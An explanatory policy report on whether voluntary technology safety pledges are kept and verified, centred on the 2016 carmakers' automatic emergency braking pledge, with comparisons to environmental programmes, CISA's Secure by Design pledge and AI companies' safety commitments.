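# Do industry technology safety pledges get kept, and how is compliance verified?

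## What a safety pledge is and how outsiders can check one

A safety pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise by companies to do something for safety that no law requires when they make it. In March 2016, twenty carmakers pledged that nearly all their new cars in the United States would have automatic emergency braking as standard by September 2022. This system senses an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver is too slow. A company that makes a pledge is a signatory, and the government body or organisation that draws up the terms and gathers the signatories is the broker. The carmakers' pledge had two brokers: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. A tracker is anyone other than the signatory who follows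 and publishes whether the signatory is keeping its pledge. IIHS (2016) committed to reporting progress every year with NHTSA, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports agreed to help, so all three were trackers.

Governments have sought promises of this kind since the mid-1980s, especially to curb pollution, and much of the research on them comes from that field. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, put the number of voluntary environmental programmes at perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. They sort the programmes by whether a government writes the terms and invites firms to join, the two sides negotiate them, or firms or their trade association write them alone. Some pledges mix these types. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched the Secure by Design pledge, which asks makers of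 business software for a year's good-faith effort on seven security goals. Manufacturers join by sending an email, but an industry coalition also worked with the agency on the text and was happy that the agency took feedback, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Promotes Secure by Design Principles with Industry Pledge*.

A safety pledge applies only to the companies that sign it, and they risk mostly embarrassment if they break it, whereas a law applies to every company in its field and usually carries a penalty. In September 2026 six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A pledge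 also differs from a contract, which the other party can enforce in court. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, for example, is "voluntary and not legally binding" according to its text. Some negotiated agreements are close to contracts. Under Project XL, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) excused individual firms from particular rules if they could show better environmental results by other means.

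A technical standard specifies how to do something, or how well, but doesn't commit anyone to doing it. A pledge can include a standard. For example, the carmakers' braking systems had to earn at least an "advanced" rating in the track tests that IIHS already ran. A pledge is harder to distinguish from a company's private policy, which the company can write, change or scrap as it likes. AI companies' safety frameworks began as private policies. A safety framework is a company's published rules for which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger. OpenAI had adopted one in 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks if they had not already done so, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Those companies had now publicly promised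 to have a framework, but they could still largely decide what went into it.

### Why governments ask and companies agree

Pledges appeal to governments partly because they can be faster than regulation. NHTSA estimated that the carmakers' pledge would make emergency braking standard three years sooner than the formal regulatory process could. A government can often set up a voluntary programme by administrative decision rather than legislation, and Coglianese and Nash note that this appeals most in times of political gridlock and tight budgets. Firms can choose how to meet the goal, presumably in the cheapest way, and their managers know better than officials which improvements are cheap. A pledge can also cover companies in several countries. The Seoul signatories included Amazon, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and no single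 parliament could have bound them all.

Some governments also prefer not to regulate. RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), a study from the British bird conservation charity, describes a 2010 UK principle that ministers should introduce new regulation only after showing that alternatives such as voluntary schemes would not work. Böhringer and Rutherford attribute a similar reluctance in many wealthy countries to fear of the effect on production and employment. But pledges still cost governments money. The EPA spent about $352 million on its voluntary programmes in 2006. They also take up officials' time, which leaves less for inspecting the worst polluters.

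Reputation is the reason companies most readily give for making a pledge. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that the 2026 accord was meant to give "the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). This fits research on environmental programmes, which shows that the firms that join tend to spend more on advertising. Managers' own convictions also matter, and in some companies a pledge mostly confirms what the people in charge already wanted to do.

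The other major reason firms make pledges is regulation. In one economic model that Coglianese and Nash describe, firms do more voluntarily as the threat of a law grows, because a good enough voluntary effort may persuade a regulator to delay the law. Böhringer and Rutherford observe that campaigns for voluntary agreements did lead several countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes. A firm that expects a law eventually may also want to be on good terms with whoever writes it. The book chapter *Calling all volunteers* describes firms that regulate themselves in the hope of preferential treatment later.

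People have long disagreed about whether pledges delay laws or prepare the way for them. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* describes supporters and critics drawing opposite conclusions from the same programme. The first White House commitments on AI, in July 2023, raised the question again, and Ee and O’Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* left open whether they would support regulation or block it. Not everyone close to the companies hopes pledges will block regulation. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the AI company xAI, welcomed the Seoul pledge as groundwork for domestic regulation.

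These motives make a long list of signatories hard to interpret. Nearly everyone in an industry may sign because the cause is good or because the terms require little. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in which the programmes that offer the most tend to attract the fewest members, because governments set demanding entry terms when the rewards are large. Reviewers of one popular EPA programme attributed its high membership to how easy it was to join.

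### Three questions that people run together

A safety pledge can work in at least three senses: the company does what it promised, the pledge causes it to do so, and people become safer. IIHS's forecast that the carmakers' pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025 depended on all three. It assumed that the carmakers would keep their promise, credited the pledge with achieving this three years sooner than a regulation would have, and drew on research in which the promised kind of braking system cut rear-end crashes by 40 percent.

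Whether a company kept its pledge depends on whether one judges it by the pledge's exact words or by its purpose, the safety gain those words were meant to bring. A company can satisfy the words without achieving the purpose. For example, CISA asks signatories to reduce default passwords, the factory-set passwords that every copy of a product shares, and accepts as a sign of progress a blog post on how the manufacturer is moving away from them. The post can be truthful while thousands of customers still run machines with the old password.

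To show that a pledge caused an improvement, which researchers call additionality, outsiders must compare signatories with similar companies that never signed, or with the trend before the pledge. Often nobody collected the data. The EPA's Performance Track programme gave public recognition and lighter inspection to facilities that promised to go beyond their legal duties. The agency never gathered figures on emissions from non-members, so it could not show that members had made any improvement they would not have made anyway, as Coglianese points out in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*. Comparison is also difficult when nearly every company signs. The signatories of the braking pledge made up more than 99 percent of the American car market, which left almost no one to compare them with.

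Safety is measured, if at all, by counting crashes, break-ins or injuries, and these figures can mislead. CISA warns that a manufacturer's count of published software flaws may rise for a while as it gets better at finding and reporting them. The problem is worse for the gravest dangers from AI, which are supposed never to happen, because a year without a catastrophe could result from good precautions or from luck. Even a yes to all three questions would leave open the question of cost, so the OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* assesses economic efficiency and administrative costs separately from environmental effect.

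### Four grades of evidence

Most disputes about pledges are over whether the company did what it said. The evidence on this varies widely in quality, depending mostly on how much of it the company controls. In the strict sense, verification means using evidence the company does not control to establish that it did what it promised.

The weakest evidence is a self-report, a company's own account of what it has done that nobody else has checked. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* web page, for instance, links to signatories' accounts of their own progress, and CISA states that it does not "enforce nor verify adherence" to the pledge. A self-report can be accurate and still mislead, because the company chooses the products, the period and the measure. Coglianese and Nash cite a study of a US Department of Energy greenhouse gas registry whose participants reported reductions while their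 emissions increased. A company that publishes nothing may not have done the work, or may have done it and seen no reason to write about it.

A filed report with figures is harder to fudge. The carmakers each sent NHTSA a yearly account of how much of their fleet had the promised brakes, and the brokers promised to post these reports in a public docket. Outsiders can compare a company's figures with last year's, with a competitor's, and sometimes with the cars in the showroom. The figures still come from the companies, and NHTSA published the first year's with the words "as reported by manufacturer". The results also depend on what is counted. The manufacturers reported the share of vehicles produced with the brakes, while Consumer Reports counted the models that had them as a standard feature. A carmaker that sold the brakes as a popular paid option would look well advanced on the first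 measure but score zero on the second.

Outsiders can also judge compliance by reading what companies publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for 16 AI companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the commitments into indicators, which are yes-or-no questions used to score a broad promise. For example, they split a commitment to empower safety teams, advance research and privacy, and protect children into four indicators, the last of which was whether the company takes steps to protect children. With this method, outsiders make the judgement but still depend on the company for evidence. A score of zero means that the researchers' search found no sufficient public document, so the company may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reasons not to disclose some practices, such as how they protect model weights (the files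 of learned numbers that make up an AI model) from theft. A score of one may rest on a claim that no outsider has tested.

Promises to publish something are an exception that matters for AI, because outsiders can check them by reading what was published. Anyone can find out whether a Seoul signatory has published a safety framework, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, compares the contents of several. But readers cannot tell from a framework whether the company follows it when a release date is near.

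The strongest evidence comes from an outsider's own test or audit. IIHS runs cars at 12 and 25 miles per hour on a track and measures how much the brakes slow them. In an audit, an outside party with access to a company's records and practices examines them against a stated standard. The EPA's inspector general, for example, examined Performance Track and found that many members had not met their commitments, despite their public status as environmental leaders.

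Tests and audits can also miss things. A car that brakes well at 25 miles per hour on a track may do worse on a motorway, or with a pedestrian in front of it. An auditor sees what the company chooses to show, and can honestly pass almost anything if the standard is vague. It also matters who chooses the auditor, who pays and who can read the findings. Even a good test of a car can't show whether the carmaker would have fitted the brakes without the pledge.

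### Six pledges from 2016 to 2026

The number of signatories depends on the date. Secure by Design began with 68 companies, according to Security Magazine's *CISA announces Secure by Design pledges from leading tech providers*, and CISA later counted over 250. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the Seoul commitments, records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

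| Pledge | Year | Broker | Signatories | What they promised | Who tracked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 2016 | NHTSA and IIHS | 20 carmakers | The brakes as standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022, and on heavier trucks by September 2025 | NHTSA, IIHS and Consumer Reports |
| EU code of conduct on illegal hate speech online | 2016 | European Commission | 4 platform companies at first | To review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours | European Commission, with civil-society groups |
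| White House AI commitments | 2023 | White House | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Eight commitments on product safety, system security and public trust | No official mechanism; Wang and colleagues scored the companies |
| Secure by Design | 2024 | CISA | 68 at first, later over 250 | A year's good-faith effort on seven software security goals | CISA lists self-reports without verifying them |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 2024 | UK and South Korea | 16 at first | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below set thresholds | METR compares published frameworks |
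| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 2026 | White House | 6 AI companies | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee | Outside auditors, who report to each company's board committee |

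## When a pledge counts as kept, tested on automatic emergency braking

The last deadline in the carmakers' pledge on automatic emergency braking (AEB) passed in August 2026, and all twenty signatories met it, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Because the terms were exact and the companies reported against them for years, we can say fairly precisely in what sense the carmakers kept their word and where the wording let them do less than a car buyer might have expected.

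### What the carmakers promised

The pledge required automatic braking and a forward collision warning, which alerts the driver when the car's radar, cameras or lasers detect a likely crash. Ten carmakers signed up in September 2015, according to NHTSA's parent department, U.S. DOT (2015), and ten more had joined by March 2016. Each company then sent a letter of commitment. Beuse (2016), an NHTSA official, filed all the letters in a public online docket with *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology*. The letters share a template, and Ford's still has the placeholder "(Name of automaker)" in the clause that sets the dates. Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, wrote that it "plans to conform" and attached the blank template.

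Under the letters, each company would make AEB standard on "substantially all" of its new vehicles for the American market, which meant 95 percent. Vehicles with a gross weight rating (the most a vehicle may weigh when loaded) of up to 8,500 pounds had to reach that share by the production year running from 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2023. Those between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, such as the Ford F-250 Super Duty pickup and the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 van, had until the production year ending in August 2026. By then, according to IIHS, 95 percent of all a company's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds had to have AEB.

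Companies could leave police and emergency vehicles out of the count. They could also leave out models due for redesign or retirement within a year of the deadline, as long as any replacement came with AEB. Cars with manual gearboxes had two extra years, until the production year ending in August 2025.

The letters also set a minimum for how well the system had to work. In the braking test, which IIHS designed in 2013, a car approaches a stationary target five times at 12 mph and five times at 24 mph (25 in IIHS's announcements). The system passes if it cuts the car's speed by an average of more than 10 mph at either speed, or more than 5 mph at both. The warning has to come at least 2.4 seconds before impact when the car ahead is braking, and at least 2.0 seconds before when it is moving slowly. NHTSA's procedure also includes a warning test in which the car ahead has stopped, but the pledge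 did not require companies to pass it.

### How the tracking worked

After each production year, a carmaker counted the vehicles it had built for the American market and how many of them had an AEB system that met the pledge's terms. The carmaker itself attested that the system performed as required. It filed its figures in the docket by 31 October, using what NHTSA described in 2019 as a standard reporting format. The brokers then published a table naming every maker and giving its percentage. In several years, Consumer Reports' count of models with standard AEB appeared alongside the table. Once a company had shown that it met the target, it could stop filing and "expect to be deemed as having fulfilled" its obligations.

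None of the yearly announcements mentions an audit of the production counts. NHTSA first listed BMW at 58 percent for 2017, but its 2019 table lists 28 percent for the same year, with no explanation. In its letter, BMW promised a yearly figure for vehicles "with an AEB system", whereas Audi, Ford, General Motors and Honda promised to count vehicles that conformed to the pledge's specifications. BMW may have first counted every car with some form of automatic braking and later corrected the figure, but that is a guess. The counts also included systems that were fitted at the factory but not working. Tesla reported 99.8 percent for 2017, although the feature was inactive on some of its cars for part of that year.

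Still, a carmaker could not easily have invented its numbers. A car's specification sheet shows whether AEB is standard, Consumer Reports compiled this information model by model, and IIHS ran its own track tests on many of the cars. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019) reports that many of the standard systems earned "superior" in those tests, a better grade than the pledge required. The evidence was therefore company data that outsiders could partly check, which is better than self-reporting alone but falls short of strict verification.

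Some companies scored lower in the official table than in Consumer Reports' count. In 2017 every Volvo passenger car had low-speed automatic braking, but only 68 percent of Volvos counted because some lacked the required warning. Jaguar Land Rover had not reported that its systems met the performance terms, and it scored zero for the year to August 2020, while Consumer Reports found AEB standard on all of its 2021 models. The company's official score rose to 60 percent the following year. Some of that increase may have come from newly certified systems or small changes to existing ones, rather than from adding automatic braking to cars that had lacked it.

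### From 2017 to 2026

Fewer than a third of the signatories' new vehicles had conforming AEB in 2017, and about half did in 2018, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz were above 95 percent from the first report. The table below covers eight other makers. Its figures for the first three years come from NHTSA, and the rest come from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Each figure is the percentage of a maker's vehicles up to 8,500 pounds that had conforming AEB in the production year ending that August. An asterisk marks a figure IIHS carried over from an earlier report.

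| Maker | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+* |
| Ford | 1 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Stellantis (Fiat Chrysler) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96* |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
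| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Makers (of 20) that had reached 95 percent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |

Several companies left most of the work until late. Stellantis raised its share of vehicles with automatic emergency braking from 43 to 96 percent in a single year. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati and Porsche reached the target only in the final year allowed, with General Motors going from 73 to 98 percent. The pledge had no intermediate targets, so these delays didn't break it, but many customers went without the system in the meantime. About one in seven light vehicles that Fiat Chrysler built in the year to August 2020 had it, when almost every new Toyota did.

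The tables at least let critics single out the slow companies. In 2019 David Friedman of Consumer Reports said that General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover were "letting their customers down", and that further delay would signal the need for mandatory standards. A year later he wanted the laggards, "especially Fiat Chrysler", to set out exactly how they would catch up. In Consumer Reports' 2021 *Joint IIHS-CR release*, IIHS president David Harkey described the companies' final push as evidence that a rapid rollout is possible, but it is also evidence that they could probably have moved sooner.

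Progress on heavier vehicles was slower and more uneven. Only five signatories make them for the American market. In the year to August 2020, Ford had AEB on 62 percent of its heavier vehicles, Fiat Chrysler on 11 percent and Nissan on 9 percent, while General Motors and Mercedes-Benz had it on none. By August 2023, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had equipped all of theirs, Ford 78 percent, Stellantis 47 percent and General Motors 6 percent. Even so, IIHS counted all of them except Stellantis as having already met the 2026 target. Stellantis reported AEB on 100 percent of its heavier vehicles for the year to August 2026, and that filing completed the pledge.

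### The letter and the purpose

Judged by the pledge's wording, the carmakers' record is close to perfect, but the evidence has some gaps. The 2023 figures for BMW, Stellantis, Tesla and Toyota repeat earlier ones, because companies that had reached 95 percent did not have to file again. The tables therefore have no new data from these four for the production year named in the deadline. A company could fall below the target after reaching it, as Honda did. Honda reached 96 percent in 2021, fell to 93 percent in 2022 because of supply problems and was at 100 percent in 2023. The drop is public only because Honda kept reporting; otherwise the tables would have continued to show 96 percent.

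Compliance is harder to judge for the heavier vehicles because the wording can be read two ways. In March 2016 IIHS announced that AEB would be standard on "virtually all" trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds by September 2025, which seems to set a target for those trucks alone. The letters also give the heavier class its own date. Honda, which sold no such vehicles, promised that if it ever did, it would make AEB standard on "substantially all such vehicles". But IIHS calculated the 95 percent across all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, and it said in 2026 that the commitment had set no separate target for the heavier class.

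On IIHS's reading, a company could meet the final deadline without putting AEB on a single heavy truck. Suppose a carmaker builds 1,000,000 vehicles in a year, including 40,000 heavy trucks, and fits AEB to all of its light vehicles but none of the trucks. It scores 96 percent and has kept the pledge. If heavy trucks had their own 95 percent target, the company would have to equip 38,000 of them to meet it. Any company whose heavy trucks make up 5 percent or less of production could keep the pledge in the same way, provided it equips enough of its light vehicles.

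In 2023, General Motors had AEB on 98 percent of its light vehicles and 6 percent of its heavier ones, and passed the combined threshold. It could have passed with those figures only if the heavier vehicles were no more than 3 or 4 percent of its production. General Motors and Ford didn't have to report again after passing. When IIHS announced the pledge's completion, it named Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis as having equipped all their heavier vehicles, but gave no new percentage for Ford or General Motors. It's therefore unclear whether those two companies kept their promise under the stricter reading of the 2016 wording.

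Harkey said AEB is especially important on heavier passenger vehicles because of the danger they pose to other people on the road. About one in five registered passenger vehicles in the United States is a pickup, and pickups tend to get safety technology later than other types, according to *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023). Most pickups are light enough to fall under the earlier deadline, but the pooled count let automakers keep delaying AEB on the largest ones.

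The exemption for manual gearboxes mattered less, though it could make a company's score look odd beside other figures. Subaru reported AEB on 99 percent of its vehicles in 2020, while Consumer Reports found it standard on only 57 percent of Subaru's 2021 models. Three models came with a manual gearbox as standard, and Subaru didn't offer AEB with a manual, so buyers of those models had to pay extra for an automatic to get it. By 2023, more than three-quarters of the signatories had AEB on over 95 percent of their vehicles, even counting manuals.

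A more serious objection is that the braking test was easy. A car could pass by slowing from 12 mph to just under 2 mph, even if it did not brake in the 24 mph test, or by taking a little over 5 mph off its speed in both tests. In the second case, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 24 mph would still hit it at nearly 19 mph, with about 60 percent of its original energy. The pledge did not require braking at motorway speeds or for pedestrians. When IIHS began looking for a tougher test in 2022, it was considering speeds of up to 45 mph, which would cover 43 percent of police-reported rear-end crashes, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Evaluating Higher-Speed Test for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog (2016) had complained from the start that the carmakers were promising only "a limited version" of the technology.

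IIHS replies, with good evidence, that the systems on many current models perform far better than the pledge required. By 2022 most manufacturers' standard systems earned the top grade in the original test. Because the test no longer separated good systems from mediocre ones, IIHS dropped it from the criteria for its safety awards. In 2024 it introduced a replacement that uses higher speeds and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. In one later round, 22 of 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating, according to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Make Big Strides in Front Crash Prevention*. The low minimum did not stop carmakers from building better systems, which the letters had expressly left them free to do.

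But this reply relies on later improvements that carmakers had not promised. IIHS attributes part of the improvement to its later tests, including one for pedestrian detection. Performance is also uneven. Most of the vehicles that did poorly in the new test failed to slow enough at 37 mph with a passenger-car target straight ahead, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*, and some systems still had trouble with motorcycles. In preliminary government tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives this as a reason to delay the federal AEB standard to 2031. In 2026, almost every new car had some form of automatic braking, but buyers still had to look up how well it worked.

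### Whether crashes fell

IIHS originally forecast 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries prevented by 2025. By December 2019 it had raised the forecast to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries, and it repeated the new numbers in each of the next four years. Both forecasts started from research on how much AEB reduces rear-end crashes. The original counted only the crashes prevented during the three years that NHTSA expected the pledge to save.

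The original forecast used a 40 percent reduction that IIHS had published in January 2016. IIHS later added data from another carmaker and another year of crashes from some states, which raised the estimate to 50 percent, and to 56 percent for rear-end crashes that caused injuries, according to IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016). This change cannot fully explain the higher forecast, because a rise from 40 to 50 percent would only increase the number of prevented crashes from 28,000 to 35,000. Some other input must have changed, perhaps the number of cars that IIHS expected to have the brakes, but its yearly announcements give only the effect on crashes.

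The forecast is small compared with the technology's potential. IIHS calculated that automatic braking on every vehicle would have prevented at least 700,000 of the rear-end crashes that police recorded in 2013. The forecast is lower because the pledge covered only new vehicles, while most people drive older ones, and because it included only the benefit of introducing the brakes a few years sooner.

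At first, it was uncertain how far the 50 percent figure applied to the cars in the pledge. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017), the study behind the figure, used police reports from 22 states between 2010 and 2014 to compare crash rates for cars with the optional systems against the same models without them. People who pay extra for a safety feature may be more careful drivers, which could make the feature look more effective than it is. The study also distinguished systems that work only up to 19 mph from those that brake at higher speeds and also warn the driver. The pledge required the warning, but its braking test was so easy that a system that barely passed might have prevented fewer crashes than the ones in the study.

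The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a joint project of NHTSA and eleven carmakers, has since measured AEB on a much larger scale. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The non-profit MITRE Corporation, which runs PARTS and does the analysis, matched these with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Vehicles with AEB had 49 percent fewer crashes in which they ran into the back of another vehicle, according to PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). The reduction was 46 percent for 2015 to 2017 models and 52 percent for 2021 to 2023 models, so the newer systems seem to work better.

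Nobody knows how far each car was driven, so the method uses the number of times other drivers rear-end a group of cars as a rough measure of how much those cars are on the road. A car's own AEB does little to prevent those crashes. If cars without AEB rear-end others 100 times for every 100 times they are rear-ended, and cars with AEB do so only 51 times for every 100, then AEB has cut the crashes in which a car rear-ends another by 49 percent. PARTS then adjusts for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

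PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates that automatic emergency braking also reduces rear-end crashes with at least a moderate injury by 55 percent, and those with a serious injury or a death by 42 percent. The second estimate is less certain, with a plausible range of 36 to 47 percent, because such crashes are rarer. Braking for pedestrians, which the pledge did not cover, reduced crashes with people outside vehicles by only about 9 percent.

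AEB may also help heavy vehicles, such as large pickups, less than light ones. Among vehicles with AEB, each 1,000-pound decrease in weight was associated with about 4 percent fewer rear-end crashes. This slightly weakens the case for a separate heavy-truck target, although heavy vehicles can also do more damage in the crashes that remain.

These results have limits. PARTS knew whether a vehicle had left the factory with AEB but not whether the driver had switched it off. The equipment records came from carmakers that had signed the pledge, though the crash reports came from the police. For models from 2020 onwards, so few vehicles lacked AEB that PARTS had to apply a correction to avoid crediting AEB with the effects of other improvements in new cars.

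Even so, the forecast's central assumption has held up well. IIHS expected AEB to halve rear-end crashes, and in a far larger body of data it came within a percentage point of doing so. But that reduction is a rate per equipped vehicle. Calculating how many crashes the pledge prevented would require an estimate of how many of those vehicles would have lacked AEB without the pledge. Neither PARTS study includes that estimate, and IIHS did not revisit the 42,000 figure when it announced in December 2026 that the carmakers had finished.

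## Whether companies would have acted without the pledge

The carmakers did what they promised, but they might have done it anyway. Nobody can observe what a company would have done if it had never signed, so researchers usually estimate additionality, the part of a company's action that the pledge caused, by comparing how signatories and similar non-signatories changed over the same period.

### Estimating what a pledge added

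Suppose that factories whose owners signed a pollution pledge released an average of 100 tonnes of a chemical in the year before the pledge and 70 tonnes five years later. The signatories can truthfully report an average cut of 30 tonnes per factory. Over the same five years, average releases from factories whose owners didn't sign fell from 100 tonnes to 80, perhaps because cleaner equipment got cheaper. If the signatories would otherwise have followed the same path, they would have cut 20 tonnes anyway, and the pledge added 10. If the non-signatories' releases had instead fallen to 60 tonnes, the estimated effect would be minus 10, which would suggest that the pledge led signatories to cut less than they otherwise would have.

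The weak point in comparing signers with non-signers is the assumption that both groups would have followed the same path without the pledge. Companies choose whether to sign, and their reasons for signing may also affect how fast they improve. A company that has already ordered cleaner equipment can sign and take credit for a cut in pollution it was going to make anyway, which makes the pledge look more effective than it is. A company with a bad record may sign for protection or advice, and if its problems are unusually hard to fix, the comparison will understate the pledge's effect. A pledge can also change how non-signers behave, for example by drawing critics' attention to them, and the comparison then misses part of the pledge's effect.

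Comparing signers with non-signers doesn't work for automatic emergency braking (AEB), because nearly every carmaker signed and the few others are too small and unusual to stand in for General Motors or Toyota. Comparing the carmakers with their own earlier record doesn't help much either, because other pressures on them grew at the same time. In November 2015, four months before the last ten carmakers joined the pledge, NHTSA decided to list AEB as a recommended technology in its New Car Assessment Program, which gives cars their government star ratings. A month later it proposed letting AEB raise a car's overall score. IIHS already took AEB into account in its own safety awards. Carmakers that wanted good ratings therefore had a reason to install AEB even without the pledge.

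The timing of carmakers' adoption gives weaker evidence. In a May 2016 letter to NHTSA, the Center for Auto Safety (2016) and two allies pointed out that Volvo was due to have AEB on all its models by 2018 and Toyota on 25 of its 30 models by 2017. The pledge gave them until 2023, so it probably made little difference to either. It may have mattered more to General Motors, which reached the target for lighter vehicles only in the last year allowed. By then it had fitted AEB to hardly any of its heavier vehicles, which had three more years. The later deadline is the most likely reason, although heavy pickups also have different buyers and may be harder to equip. If the pledge had any effect, it was probably to speed up the slow companies.

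### The petition for a rule

The other way to judge the pledge is to compare it with the regulation that might have taken its place. In January 2016, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA from 1977 to 1981, petitioned the agency to make AEB compulsory on all light vehicles. They also wanted dynamic brake support, which adds force when a driver brakes too gently and which the pledge left out. The law gave NHTSA 120 days to reply. It took a year, and by then it could point to the pledge. In NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017), the notice that refused the petition, the agency argued roughly as follows:

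1. Government safety ratings and the pledge were already leading carmakers to fit more AEB.
2. Together with the ratings from IIHS and Consumer Reports, they would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, and the petitioners had not shown otherwise.
3. They would do so sooner. A rule would need research, a proposal, public comment and time for carmakers to adapt, which would delay standard AEB by as many as three years, and possibly longer. Having AEB that much earlier would prevent tens of thousands of crashes, according to IIHS's original forecast.
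4. A presidential order tells agencies to identify a market failure before they start a rule, and NHTSA had no evidence of one.
5. NHTSA had more urgent rules to write, including one on AEB for heavy trucks and one on communication between vehicles.
6. If the pledge disappointed, the agency could still start a rule later.

This argument supports waiting more than it supports crediting the pledge. NHTSA compared a rule with the pledge and the safety ratings combined, but the ratings would also have continued under a rule. The point about market failure is also hard to reconcile with the others. The pledge added little if carmakers were fitting AEB because buyers and ratings rewarded it, but if they needed the pledge, the market was not delivering AEB by itself. There is also a standard economic reason to suspect a market failure, because AEB protects people in the car ahead, who have no say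 in what the driver behind them buys.

In the May 2016 letter, the petitioners objected mainly that nobody could enforce the pledge. A company could abandon it at any time without telling the public, and a company whose brakes fell short had no duty to recall them. Under a federal standard, NHTSA would test for compliance, and a failure would lead to a mandatory recall. The petitioners also thought the pledge's tests were far too weak. Honda was already selling cars that could stop from 40 mph before hitting a stationary vehicle, far more than the pledge required. They predicted that such low targets would "freeze" the technology and remove the incentive to improve it for a decade.

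They also disputed that the pledge would save time. The Transportation Secretary had recently said that writing a rule takes "three to four years", and the pledge would not take full effect for more than six. In their view, the government had given up its power to enforce without getting faster results.

### What happened to the rule

In November 2021, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to write a rule on automatic braking, and NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes its terms, which are far tougher than the pledge's. New cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. They must also start braking for an imminent crash with another vehicle at up to 90 mph. Most carmakers had until September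 2029 to comply. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. The agency left it largely unchanged, and the alliance sued in January 2025. The alliance's president, John Bozzella, said the rule would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety. It was NHTSA that had argued, in 2017, that the pledge made a rule unnecessary.

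The lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025 while the Trump administration reviews the standard. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of consumer, health and insurance organisations, says carmakers already had more than five years to comply. It finds the delay especially odd because the Department of Transportation is trying to speed up the introduction of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

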